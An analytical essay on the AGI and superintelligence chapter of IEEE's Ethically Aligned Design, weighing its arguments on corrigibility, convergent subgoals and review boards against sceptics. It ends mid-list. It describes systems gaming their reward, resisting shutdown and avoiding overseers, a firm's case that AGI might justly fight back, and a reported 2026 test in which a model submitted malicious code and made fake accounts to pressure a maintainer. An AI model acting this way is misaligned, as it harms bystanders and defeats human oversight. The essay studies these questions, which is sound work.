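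Havens was more guarded about superintelligence, which he called "a very tough term" when Conn asked about it. The Asilomar Principles say that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", and Havens wanted to know whose ideals those were. He proposed referring to established human rights, as the initiative also recommended for a care robot.

This makes a good case that the two subjects share tools, but a weaker one that a single framework is enough for both, because a method for fitting machines to known norms does not explain how to control a machine whose abilities go far beyond what those norms cover.

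### Vague principles, conflicting values and unjust norms

Many people objected that principles like these cannot decide real cases. Colyer thought that very few people would disagree with Version 1's demand that AI respect human rights and dignity, but that the demand "offers little help in the way of implementation". *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues, which found that AI ethics guidelines around the world share many concepts but with very different interpretations. Havens accepted much of this. He told Conn that the more universal a principle is, the less specific it risks becoming. Everyone agrees that robots should not harm people, for example, but that agreement ends when someone raises the case of a medical robot that has to operate on a patient.

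The eight principles do not settle whether the night robot should open the bathroom door, because human rights cover both the resident's privacy and her life, and the First Edition does not rank the principles. The best defence is that the principles identify the questions the maker should answer, while research in the home supplies the answers. That is reasonable, but it means a company can endorse all eight without deciding how its robot should act.

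(A few of the principles have the opposite problem. The basis of a decision should "always be discoverable", according to the IEEE Global Initiative, which admitted in the same chapter that some systems "may defy simple explanation".)

Conflicts between values were harder to resolve. The Version 1 committee called them "moral overload" and recommended giving priority to the shared values of "the larger stakeholder groups". Colyer replied that this "seems guaranteed to produce discrimination against minorities", though he conceded that one could say the same of democracy. In the nursing home, a majority who did not mind cameras could impose one on the resident who objected. In the same chapter, the committee also asked for special attention to vulnerable groups, but did not explain how to combine the two instructions.

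The First Edition drops the rule about larger groups. Instead, it tells developers to study how people resolve such conflicts, record how the system resolves them and discuss hard cases with representatives of the community. This is an improvement, since the resident who objects to cameras is at least heard, but the First Edition still does not say how much weight her objection should have.

Some communities have bad norms. Colyer gave the treatment of women in the technology industry as an example of a norm that nobody should build into a machine, and asked whether designers could embed the norms of a better version of ourselves. The IEEE Global Initiative answered in the First Edition that human rights must limit which norms a system adopts. A robot should refuse a racist owner's demand for insulting language, because the norms of the wider community override those of an individual. It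 should also follow laws only if they do not violate "humanitarian or community moral principles". This partly answers the Virginia students' objection about the laws of slavery, but if the community itself approves of slavery, only the "humanitarian" principles would give the robot grounds to disobey.

The committee thought that if a whole community has racist or sexist practices, people there "may have to be persuaded" to accept a machine that follows international law instead. So it did not consider alignment with a community's norms enough to make a machine ethical, and someone has to decide when to overrule those norms. The committee suggested that this might require new democratic processes, but said that it could not present them in detail. A nursing home can hold a residents' meeting, but a company that sells the same system in fifty countries has no obvious equivalent.

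## The case for including superintelligence in an engineering document

A nurse can stop the night robot if it misbehaves, but the AGI committee was concerned with systems so capable that stopping them might be hard. It tried to describe that problem in terms an engineer would recognise, and its chapter is the best argument that the problem belongs to engineering. Whether an IEEE report was a good place to raise it depends on who read the report and what they did afterwards.

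### Who wrote the chapter

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah co-chaired the committee. Bourgon, an engineer by training, was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that does mathematical research on keeping very capable AI under control. Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute. The other members were Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley; Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had helped lead AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures; Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford; and Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville.

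Other people also contributed to the chapter. MIRI (2016) reported that Bourgon moderated a workshop on general AI and superintelligence at the initiative's first meeting, in The Hague. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote online that December that he had been there with Huw Price, also of Cambridge, and Anders Sandberg of FHI. He said the workshop had worked on the chapter and endorsed it.

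These people mostly knew one another's work already. The committee cited papers by Christiano, Yampolskiy, Bostrom and several MIRI researchers. They also shared a funder, the Future of Life Institute. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists Christiano and Bostrom among its research grant holders, and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) records a grant of $83,309 from the institute.

In this chapter, members of a small research community summarize their own views, which is a good way to get an accurate summary. But IEEE's name on the cover does not mean that engineers outside that community had examined the arguments and found them convincing.

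### Objectives that go wrong

The committee's first issue was badly specified objectives. A learning system is usually trained to raise a score, which is calculated by a rule called an objective function. The committee took three examples of what can go wrong from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

All three could happen to the night robot. If its maker scores it on how few falls it records, the robot could improve its score by failing to record falls, a simple case of a system gaining control over its "reward channel". If it learned its job in a bright new building, it might do badly in an old house with dim corridors, which it never encountered in training. If it learns by trial and error, it might block a resident's door all night to see whether falls decrease, an example of what researchers call unsafe exploration.

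A nurse would probably notice each of these within days. A more capable system can find more ways to raise its score, including some its designers never thought of, and can do a great deal before anyone notices.

The next step in the argument is more contested. The committee cited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the claim that sufficiently capable systems will probably adopt "convergent instrumental subgoals", intermediate aims that help with almost any final aim. A machine that is off cannot prevent falls, write poetry or make money, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to stay on, whatever its goal is. More money and computing power are also useful for nearly any goal. A system can adopt these subgoals without being programmed to fear death or love power. According to the committee, it will do so by default unless its objective function explicitly discourages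 them.

This claim is hard to fault for an ideal planner, but it is less clear that training produces ideal planners. A system might instead learn many useful habits and never reason about its own survival. The committee gave engineers arguments for the claim but no experimental evidence.

Ethically Aligned Design gave practical advice that did not depend on settling the debate over superintelligence. It advised teams to put much more effort into safety as their systems improved, and to cultivate a "safety mindset". This idea was modelled on an essay about computer security by Bruce Schneier, who thought that good security engineers habitually look for ways to make a system fail. Teams should also build and share secure places to test potentially unsafe systems. Their systems should fail gracefully when somebody feeds them hostile inputs, when they meet conditions unlike their training, and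 when their own abilities suddenly increase. Engineers already design for the first two, but the third is more unusual because bridges and aircraft do not suddenly become more capable.

### Corrigibility

The committee also recommended that teams ensure their systems are corrigible. Ideally, such a system accepts shutdown and helps its operators carry it out. This help matters when shutdown is difficult. For example, if a system runs on thousands of computers, its operators may be unable to find all its parts without its help.

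If the argument about subgoals is right, an off switch may not be enough, because a capable system would achieve less of its goal once it was off and so would have a reason to keep people away from the switch. Ordinary learning systems can have a milder version of this problem. If nurses keep stopping the night robot near the stairs, it may learn that nurses lower its score and start to avoid them.

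One of the papers the committee cited dealt with this milder version. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind had worked out how overseers could repeatedly interrupt certain learning systems without the systems learning from the interruptions. A robot built this way would treat the nurses' interventions as irrelevant to how well it was doing.

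That was real progress, but it covered only some kinds of learner, and nobody had a general solution. In its review of 2016, MIRI rated its progress on "error tolerance", the area that included its work on corrigibility, as "limited", although it had predicted "modest". So the committee was telling engineers to ensure a property that its co-chair's organisation did not know how to guarantee.

This recommendation is defensible as a research goal, since the committee also asked teams to contribute to safety research. But most engineers who see "ensure" in an IEEE document will expect somebody to know how to do it. Engineers could not have complied with this recommendation in 2016, except perhaps for simple systems.

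### Why safety has to come early

The committee's second issue was that adding safety to a highly capable system late in its development may be difficult. Its example was the human brain, which natural selection produced by hill-climbing, a kind of search that keeps small changes that help. The brain works, but nobody designed it to be easy to understand. The committee wrote that rebuilding a brain so that people could trust it with "unchecked power" would "be quite an engineering feat".

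AI systems produced by pure brute-force search might be hard to align. The other extreme would be a perfectly rational system that is easy to understand. The committee expected real systems to fall somewhere between the two, and advised teams to choose a development method early on that would lead to a system they could align.

Deep learning, which was behind many of the advances of the time, also finds its solutions through a long series of small improvements, and another Version 1 committee called it a growing source of "black-box" software. An engineer who took the advice seriously would have had to ask whether the field's most successful method was the wrong one. The AGI committee named gradient descent, the main procedure for training deep learning systems, as an example of hill-climbing, but it did not pursue the implication.

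Its best illustration came from the history of programming. The language C stores text as a row of characters followed by a zero, which marks the end. HELLO takes six bytes of memory, five for the letters and one for the zero. The designers could instead have stored the text's length in front of it, but for a text of 300 characters the length would take two bytes, while the zero takes one. C's method therefore saves a little memory, and the code that handles text stored this way is elegant.

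A program that copies a text in this format keeps going until it reaches the zero, because the text doesn't record its length. If a programmer sets aside ten bytes for a user's name and somebody sends forty, the last thirty overwrite whatever the program keeps next in its memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take control of the program. This is a buffer overflow, which the IEEE Global Initiative described as still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability. Storing the length would not prevent the problem by itself, because the program would still have to compare it with the space available, but it would make the comparison easy. By the time the danger was widely understood, an enormous amount of software relied on the old format.

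An AI team can get into the same position if it chooses a training method for its speed and good results, then discovers years later that nobody can tell what goal the system is pursuing. By then the only remedy may be to start again, which few companies would do with a competitor close behind.

The analogy suits its readers, who know about buffer overflows and can see the point without believing anything about superintelligence. But it overstates how much was known about AI safety in 2016. C's designers could have used a safer alternative, whereas AI teams had no agreed list of methods that were easier to align, so even a careful team could not be sure which of its choices would turn out badly. The analogy also understates the danger. Programmers have been patching buffer overflows for decades, and the world has put up with the damage, but the committee was worried about a system whose first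 serious failure might leave nobody able to patch it.

*Ethically Aligned Design* summed up its advice as "safe by design". If everything goes to plan, such a system should not need its safety precautions, because it has no incentive to do what they are there to prevent. External restrictions are worth having, but only as a backup.

### Review boards and their triggers

The other two issues concern people. The committee wrote that researchers are "always subject to cognitive biases" and may be too optimistic about their own work. It recommended that organisations set up review boards for projects that aim to build very capable and autonomous systems, as universities and hospitals do for research on human subjects. The boards should consist of impartial experts from different fields and follow a project from its start.

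Teams should also decide in advance which events will trigger a special review. The committee gave three examples: a system performs dramatically better than expected, it rapidly improves itself, or it fails to be corrigible. Most teams would welcome the first, so if they decide only afterwards whether it is alarming, they will have a strong reason to carry on. Doctors who run drug trials similarly write down before the trial begins which results would make them stop it.

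The committee said review boards would benefit researchers too, by giving them "peace of mind" about their work and protecting their companies from lawsuits and bad publicity. This was a shrewd argument, because nobody could force a company to set up a board, but the lack of compulsion also made the proposal weak. A company would choose its own board's members, and the committee did not say what should happen if the company overrode the board's objections.

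The boards would have had unusual questions to consider, including whether certain AI systems, or the simulations they run, might have moral weight.

Most of Ethically Aligned Design is about helping engineers make better ethical choices, but the AGI committee also recommended designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". It is unwise to rely on a team's virtue if that team might control a technology that could transform the world's economy and politics. The committee did not explain how to make such a design. The goal is also hard to reconcile with corrigibility, because a system that does whatever its operators want is only as good as they are, while one that can refuse them is harder to correct.

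### Openness about safety research

By 2016 much AI research had moved into companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their results secret. The committee wanted safety research to stay open, with researchers free to discuss safety problems with people at other companies and in other countries. It also wanted them to be able to tell the wider research community, "without fear of retribution", if their own laboratory was not following the best safety practices.

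For other AI research, the committee thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut". It cited a paper on openness that Bostrom had finished that April, which considered, among other things, how publishing results might affect a race between rival developers. Everyone benefits when a method for making systems safer is published, but publishing a method for making them more powerful also helps the least careful developers.

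The distinction is sensible, but many results fit both categories. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the product easier to sell. A company could justify publishing it as a safety result or keeping it secret as a product feature. The committee gave no test for telling the two apart. It hoped that groups such as the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had just founded, might establish norms.

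It ended by asking developers to adopt Bostrom's "common good principle", that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar Principles later used nearly the same words. Havens's question about whose ideals those were applies here too.

### What changed in Version 2

The committee revised the chapter during 2017. MIRI (2017) mentioned in its July newsletter that Bourgon had moderated an IEEE workshop for that purpose. The committee kept the four issues and added a good deal of material around them.

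The later version of *Ethically Aligned Design* added definitions and cited a survey of experts' forecasts. Version 1 had not indicated when superintelligence might arrive, and timing matters a lot to an engineer deciding what to work on. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's podcast *FLI 2016* (2016) that if human-level AI were eight years away, "we should be freaking out right now", while if it were infinitely far off, nuclear weapons and global warming deserved more of the attention. He thought most people expected it in thirty to fifty years. Such a survey shows only what experts believe, but it was the best evidence on timing available.

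The committee also brought in the Asilomar Principles, which 1,273 AI researchers had signed by the end of 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). This partly answers the objection that the chapter contained only the views of insiders. However, signatories may not have thought hard about each of the 23 principles, and Mallah's employer had organised the conference that produced them.

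Version 2 recommended technical work on systems that learn from human feedback. People tell such a system whether they like what it does, and it works out what they want. This addresses the first issue directly, because nobody has to write the objective function by hand. But people make mistakes and contradict themselves. Owain Evans of FHI and two colleagues had already tried to allow for this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a paper supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

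The passage on review boards became more sceptical in Version 2. In Version 1, the IEEE Global Initiative had presented the boards of Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, as examples to follow. In Version 2, the committee expressed doubts about whether DeepMind's board gave outsiders much reason for confidence.

Finally, the committee called for an end to the stigma attached to safety work. This reads strangely beside IEEE's own summary of Version 2, which has a heading about "Alleged" AGI. In the same document, IEEE was distancing itself from a subject that the committee wanted researchers to treat as respectable.

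### What IEEE's name was worth

The stigma was the main reason to include superintelligence in the report. People who worried about superintelligence in 2016 cared a great deal about being taken seriously. Aguirre recalled that only a couple of years earlier they had been "tiny communities" with no funding. In the same Future of Life Institute podcast, Mallah was most excited about "the continued mainstreaming of AI safety research", and David Stanley, a volunteer coordinator, spoke of "helping to legitimize the field".

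A document from IEEE could help a doctoral student persuade a supervisor that corrigibility is a real subject. Bostrom's book might not be enough, since the supervisor may have heard that it is science fiction. An IEEE document is harder to dismiss, and the supervisor may well be a member. The student can point to a page where engineers recommend this research, with references.

MIRI, a small institute with unusual ideas, had more to gain from this than most. In September 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, published several reviews of MIRI's research. MIRI itself described them as "generally quite critical", though Open Philanthropy still gave it $500,000 that year. Three months after the reviews, the IEEE report recommended MIRI's new research agenda in the same sentence as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from Google Brain.

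The example of the student is plausible but hard to check, since people rarely record what persuaded them. It is also hard to separate IEEE's effect from that of other events at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute credited its own open letters, and the $7.1 million it had awarded to 37 research teams, with making AI safety mainstream. Mallah credited DeepMind and Google Brain, whose papers had "lent additional credibility to the space". The White House had also acknowledged long-term concerns in its reports on AI, cautiously, but probably with at least as much weight as a draft by IEEE volunteers.

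The second part of the argument is that the report could reach IEEE's members, most of whom the Future of Life Institute would have struggled to contact. Other bodies also passed the report on. In an article on ethics, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, directed its members to Version 2.

We can't tell from that how many people read the AGI chapter. The NSPE article went on to set out the society's position on driverless cars, so its readers may have had other chapters in mind. IEEE offered a more relevant audience than the general public, but apparently not one with much interest in the subject, judging by one small measure. *A Conversation with...Richard Mallah*, an interview for IEEE's TechEthics series, shows about 800 views, while the Future of Life Institute counted tens of millions for *Slaughterbots*, its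 2017 video about autonomous weapons.

It may also have been the wrong audience for the chapter's central recommendation. If safety depends on choices that teams make early in development, the people making those choices most need to hear about it. In 2016 there were perhaps a few hundred of them, and most worked in a handful of laboratories. An engineer who designs power stations can agree with the whole chapter and have no way to act on it. The best reply is that nobody could know in 2016 who would be building such systems ten years later, and that today's engineering students will hold some of those jobs.

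The chapter also took little of MIRI's research time, because MIRI sent its chief operating officer and its half-dozen researchers could carry on with their mathematics. MIRI's executive director named the hours its researchers had put into writing up results as one of its main errors of 2016, but nobody at MIRI appears to have regretted the time spent on the IEEE chapter. If the seven pages brought even a few good people into the field, they were probably worth the effort. However, this reasoning leaves out any harm the chapter might have done to the rest of the report, or to the way people thought about catastrophic risk.

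### The reception among people who already worried

Readers who had followed the subject for years had mixed reactions to Version 1. In an online discussion soon after its release, one was amazed that an IEEE document cited Bostrom, Omohundro and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thanked MIRI for its work.

Other readers were less impressed. One pointed out that the report did not explain how to build a safe superintelligence, though it was unclear how a committee could have done better. Another thought parts of it were so bad that serious people would dismiss the rest. A third thought it was full of fashionable phrases with little substance and mainly expressed a wish to regulate. That reader was especially amused by the suggestion that police officers should give talks on AI safety in schools.

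Most of these complaints were about other chapters, and they point to a weakness in the argument from legitimacy. IEEE's reputation helped the AGI chapter, but the chapter appeared in the same document as whatever the other committees wrote. A reader who laughed at the police officers might not go on to page 49. Still, the chapter was not meant for these readers, who had already read Bostrom. A text that seemed thin to them could still be new to an electrical engineer.

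Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the critics in the same discussion. He thought the important thing was that a major IEEE document now had a good section on long-term safety, and he was confident that the section would have been terrible if safety researchers had not turned up to write it. Another participant similarly said that people underestimate how much they can achieve just by showing up.

This is a good argument for safety researchers taking part if IEEE was going to cover superintelligence anyway, but it does not show that IEEE should have covered it. The April 2016 announcement did not mention the subject, so without those researchers there might have been no chapter on it, rather than a bad one.

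### Influence or only a citation

Taking part clearly got the researchers' ideas into print, but showing that it influenced anyone would require finding someone who acted differently as a result.

Safety researchers also sat on other committees of the IEEE Global Initiative. Besides Avin, Bourgon and Tallinn, the initiative listed Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh under General Principles, and Stephen Cave, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, under embedding values. Their influence may explain Version 1's demand that all AI be "verifiably safe and secure", but many engineers would ask for the same thing, and nobody recorded who proposed it. The First Edition dropped the demand.

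Mallah told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast that he had been "sort of representing FLI's positions" at IEEE on autonomous weapons and long-term safety. He said that the United Nations had taken the report "pretty seriously" and that the report may have influenced the decision to take up autonomous weapons formally in 2017.

There are reasons to doubt this. The UN's decision came in the same month as Version 1, which left little time for a long draft to change any government's mind. The Future of Life Institute also said its 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which had circulated for over a year, had contributed to the decision. And the decision concerned weapons, which Version 1 covered in a separate chapter. At best, the episode would show that governments read IEEE reports, not that anyone had acted on the chapter about superintelligence.

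The organisations' own accounts suggest that they had modest expectations for the chapter. In January 2017 MIRI listed the release of Version 1 as "big news" and mentioned that it had helped to draft the AGI section. In March its review of 2016 listed the work as a single item under "general activities". The Future of Humanity Institute gave its work with IEEE one sentence in a seven-page review. The Future of Life Institute did not include IEEE among its major accomplishments for 2016, although its director of AI projects had co-chaired the committee. If any of the three had seen signs that the chapter was changing what companies did, they would have had good reason to tell their donors.

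Taking part also didn't give the researchers much say in what happened next. In January 2019, Bourgon's biography in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a conference list, still described him as co-chair of the AGI committee, though it used the initiative's 2016 name and may have been out of date. Two months later the First Edition came out without the chapter. IEEE's plans for a renewed Global Initiative now mention "Safety by Design", a term that safety engineers in many fields use and that nothing connects to the committee's similar phrase.

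Writing for engineers in 2016, Bourgon's committee asked companies to set up review boards. Bourgon later became MIRI's chief executive. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the appointment and a new top priority, "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and put more hope in agreements between governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

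## The case against including superintelligence

Some people who doubted the danger from superintelligence worked on *Ethically Aligned Design*. One was Alan Winfield, who co-chaired the committee on general principles. *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014), published in the *Guardian* two years before Version 1 appeared, argued that "doomsayers" who expected ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity were wrong. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, was also a member of the initiative and worked with Winfield on its proposed standard for transparency.

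Critics had three objections to including superintelligence: that AGI was too remote for engineers to plan for, that talk of superintelligence frightened the public and misled governments, and that it drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. An engineer might, for example, think AGI is near and still not want IEEE to alarm people about it.

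### Too remote for engineering advice

Engineers usually write safety rules for machines that exist, and improve the rules when something goes wrong. Winfield's model was civil aviation. In *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (Robohub, 2017), his opening statement from a British Academy debate, he said that people trust passenger aircraft because of strict regulation and thorough accident investigation, and he wanted the same for driverless cars. No superintelligence existed, so IEEE had no accidents to learn from. Winfield called the threat of a superintelligence getting out of control "a fantasy".

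The obvious reply is that the aviation method only works if people survive the accidents, which is what the AGI committee was unsure of.

Winfield also thought that people were taking the idea seriously without enough evidence. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he asked readers to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century. If he then described enough nightmares that could follow, he argued, they would want to stop all research on it at once. This is a good warning about vivid scenarios, but the comparison is unfair to AI because known physics appears to rule out faster-than-light travel, whereas human brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible.

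Bryson had more technical reasons. In *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, an essay published by BBVA OpenMind in about 2018, she pointed out that an agent with 100 possible actions has 10,000 possible two-step plans. By the same arithmetic, the number of ten-step plans is 1 followed by 20 zeros. No intelligence can search all of these, so no machine can solve every problem. Bryson also thought that even a very powerful AI would probably not be much like a person, because people's wish to compete and dominate came from evolution, and machines did not evolve. She concluded that AGI was "obviously a myth".

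This rules out an all-knowing machine, but AGI in the sense used here only has to match people, and the same arithmetic limits people too. The AGI committee did not expect machines to have human motives. Version 2 describes the human brain as one point in a vast space of possible minds, which is close to Bryson's view. The committee's argument that capable systems would avoid being switched off did not depend on those systems being ambitious.

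Bryson also had an answer to the well-known example of a chess robot that learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night. She called such examples "ludicrous", because nobody has built a chess program that can fire a gun or that has information about anything beyond the board, except perhaps the time. Designers decide what a system can perceive and do, so she thought safety was a matter for systems engineering, a discipline older than computers. This is probably the best argument that engineers needed no separate chapter on superintelligence, and it works well for any machine with few possible actions.

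In January 2017, the research team of Artificial General Intelligence Inc. responded bluntly to Version 1, writing that nobody had shown AGI to be anywhere close. The firm complained that IEEE had failed to separate research from products. It argued that a driverless car clearly puts lives at risk and needs ethical rules, while academic work on AGI does neither. The firm wanted rules for each product or industry, and fewer limits on research.

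The firm also argued that a real AGI would choose its own goals, might resent being a slave, and could be justified in fighting back, by which time "we might not be able to do anything about it". It proposed giving such machines legal rights instead of controlling them. This argument accepts the AGI committee's main premise, that people could lose control of a machine more capable than they are. It also fits badly with the firm's first argument, because if AGI is too remote to plan for, it is hard to see why planning for it badly would be so dangerous.

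### The predictions ten years later

The summary above the philosopher Luciano Floridi's 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* called true AI "utterly implausible". Bryson thought much of AI's recent growth came from using machine learning to mine what people had already discovered. She expected that growth to "soon plateau" once machines reached the limits of human knowledge.

In mathematics, AI has since gone well past those limits. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Bryson's forecast was about mining old solutions, and she did expect computers to speed up the search for new ones as well. But a reader who took it as a reason not to prepare for machines that outdo human experts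 would have been badly misled.

AI systems still fall short of people in other ways. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Bryson was right that capable machines would not be much like people, since no human mathematician who could settle a famous conjecture would fail every one of those tasks. Whether such systems count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads "across intellectual tasks". Either way, "not in the foreseeable future" was a poor guide for engineers who would still be working in 2026.

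Bryson and Winfield (2017) wrote in *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that machines already beat people at chess, Go and lip-reading, and that this had "in no sense led to machine ambition". They considered intelligence alone no more of a direct threat than strength alone.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

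Bryson's point about design is partly right, because people chose to give the model internet access and turn off its cyber safeguards. But they did not design the fake accounts. A chess program can only make legal moves, while a model that can use a computer can do most of what a person can do with one, and its designers cannot list all of those actions in advance. The model apparently took a harmful intermediate step toward a goal that people had given it, which is not evidence of ambition and is much closer to what the AGI committee had described.

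The firm's distinction between research and products also looks weaker now, since the test was not a product. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Rules that apply only to products would not cover such models if they were never sold.

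The remoteness argument is right on one point. Engineers in 2016 could not have followed the advice on corrigibility, even if everyone had agreed that AGI was ten years away. IEEE could have dealt with this by labelling the advice as a research problem, so it is more a reason to rewrite the chapter than to leave it out.

### Fear and bad policy

Winfield had personal experience of how the press treats the subject. In 2009 a science journalist, from the *Sunday Times* as he recalled, rang to ask whether he was surprised that AAAI was meeting to discuss robot ethics. He was not, and the two agreed that it was a rather dull story about scientists behaving responsibly. That Sunday the headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots". According to Robohub, Winfield spent the next couple of days on the radio explaining that they feared no such thing. (AAAI's own panel on long-term AI futures,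 which met at about that time, was sceptical of superintelligence.)

If newspapers could distort a meeting about ethics this way, they could do worse with an IEEE chapter that had "superintelligence" in its title. The story also suggests that leaving out the chapter would not have helped much, since the journalist brought up killer robots without superintelligence as a prompt. The chapter was measured in tone, and its longest example was about how the C language stores text.

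Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, made a narrower complaint in the comments on Version 2 that IEEE collected and published. She wrote that work on sustainability had shown that "fear mongering does not work", and asked IEEE to stop the imagery of "men and robots taking over". She wanted a section on the ethics of imagery and did not ask IEEE to drop superintelligence. Her advice is easy to accept, because an engineer can explain how a system might resist shutdown without such imagery.

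The more serious half of this objection concerns bad policy. In *Living with AGI*, Bryson (2018) described a meeting on AI and law where a minority of the participants believed in AGI, and she was interested in how that belief shaped their ideas about governance. She rejected the idea that researchers are close to finding a single master algorithm that would make the first country or company to find it all-powerful. AI is computation, she argued, and computation takes time, space and energy, so no algorithm can bring unlimited power. A government that believed in such an algorithm would have a strong reason to race for it and little reason to be careful.

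She accepted that a system which learns how to learn could improve exponentially, and said that "the mathematical logic is sound". But she objected that people imagined such a system as a kind of person and placed it in the future. In her view, human culture is already such a system, with its own unintended side effects. She therefore thought that colleagues who discussed a future AGI taking over human powers were mostly describing existing problems of law and government with technology added. She found some of their work "very useful", but wanted them to apply it now rather than in twenty years.

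The AGI chapter mostly escapes this criticism. It recommended that developers share safety research and build superintelligence only for everyone's benefit, and it did not promise unlimited power to whoever came first. A minister who drew the wrong lesson from it probably held that view already.

Artificial General Intelligence Inc. feared that IEEE's "umbrella thinking" would burden research with rules meant for products. A voluntary draft could hardly do that, and fear of AI has not deprived the field of funding. The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

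Broad restrictions did reach the US Congress, however, in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use, a complaint much like the firm's. The bill has not become law, and the several years of rapid AI progress that preceded it explain it better than seven pages in an IEEE draft do.

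### People already harmed

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb rather than too smart. He thought that dumb machines threaten individuals, though not humanity as a whole, and that worrying about smart ones distracted from this "real and present threat".

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, opened his comment on Version 2 with the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016. The car's autopilot failed to identify a truck, and the car hit the truck's trailer at 74 miles per hour, killing the driver, Joshua Brown, immediately. Better engineering might have saved him, and explaining the crash did not require a theory of superintelligence.

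Winfield told the British Academy audience to worry about the "rather unintelligent" systems that were already deciding on their loan applications. He wanted to know whether these systems respected people's rights, and how everyone could share in the wealth that AI creates. Bryson and Winfield added that predicting people's behaviour makes it easier to control or persecute them. When a faulty program refuses someone a loan, that person needs somebody to investigate this year. If officials and journalists have limited time for AI, attention to superintelligence leaves them less time for such cases.

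That is a powerful moral argument, but it depends on people having a fixed amount of attention, which researchers have since tested in experiments. The AGI chapter displaced little else in *Ethically Aligned Design*. It took up seven of Version 1's 136 pages, and the specialists who wrote it would probably not have written about loans instead. Winfield's committee still had its chapter. In his 2014 article, the risks he thought people were neglecting were climate change and bioterrorism, so it was not a plea for present victims either.

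A machine can be both smart and dumb in Bundy's sense. In replays of the July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Such a system is skilled enough to do damage but has terrible judgement.

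The sceptics inside the initiative seem to have tolerated the chapter. Bryson and Winfield dismissed the fear of machine takeover in their article, then on the next page listed the AGI chapter without comment among the work of the eight committees. They ended by saying they were optimistic about the initiative.

### What commenters on Version 2 wanted

Six of the first 37 submissions on Version 2, out of 73 in total, mention AGI or superintelligence by name, and none of the six includes a request to remove the chapter.

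| Commenter | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Nathan Obrien | A subtitle about "good and aligned" AI, since a badly chosen goal could end in disaster |
| Nirizujafo (no affiliation) | A statement of purpose for a future AGI to read |
| Marc Böhlen | Designers of AGI to learn from the ethical problems of current systems |
| Angie Campo and four other Virginia students | Evidence that review boards work, and less one-sided promises of prosperity |
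| Tony Nguyen and four other Virginia students | A named human responsible for what a superintelligence does |
| Martin Peterson | Machines that follow only some human values, because people are often wrong |

A seventh submission, from the faith and science forum in Ontario, commented on the AGI chapter without using either term. The forum wanted every system to have some control software that nobody, including the system itself, could change.

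Both groups of students criticised the chapter's comparison with the C language. Campo's group pointed out that programmers can avoid buffer overflows by using safer functions. Nguyen's group thought the comparison failed because C's designers had full control over their choice, while the difficulty with AI comes from how it develops by itself. Nguyen's group also came closest to opposing the chapter's aims. The committee wanted to end the stigma on safety research, but these students asked whether there should perhaps be some, since public opinion ought to count.

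Six submissions are weak evidence of support, since two were probably coursework and engineers who found the chapter silly had little reason to comment. Still, none of the first 37 commenters pressed IEEE to drop superintelligence, although later ones may have.

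## The case that the combination diluted attention to catastrophic risk

IEEE included superintelligence in a broad report on ethics in 2016 and then added other subjects. A little over two years later, it dropped superintelligence from the First Edition. To somebody who takes catastrophic risk seriously, that can look like the end of a process that began when the subject was included in such a broad report.

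As an argument, this has three premises:

1. Catastrophic risk got less room with each release of *Ethically Aligned Design*.
2. The broad ethics framework caused this.
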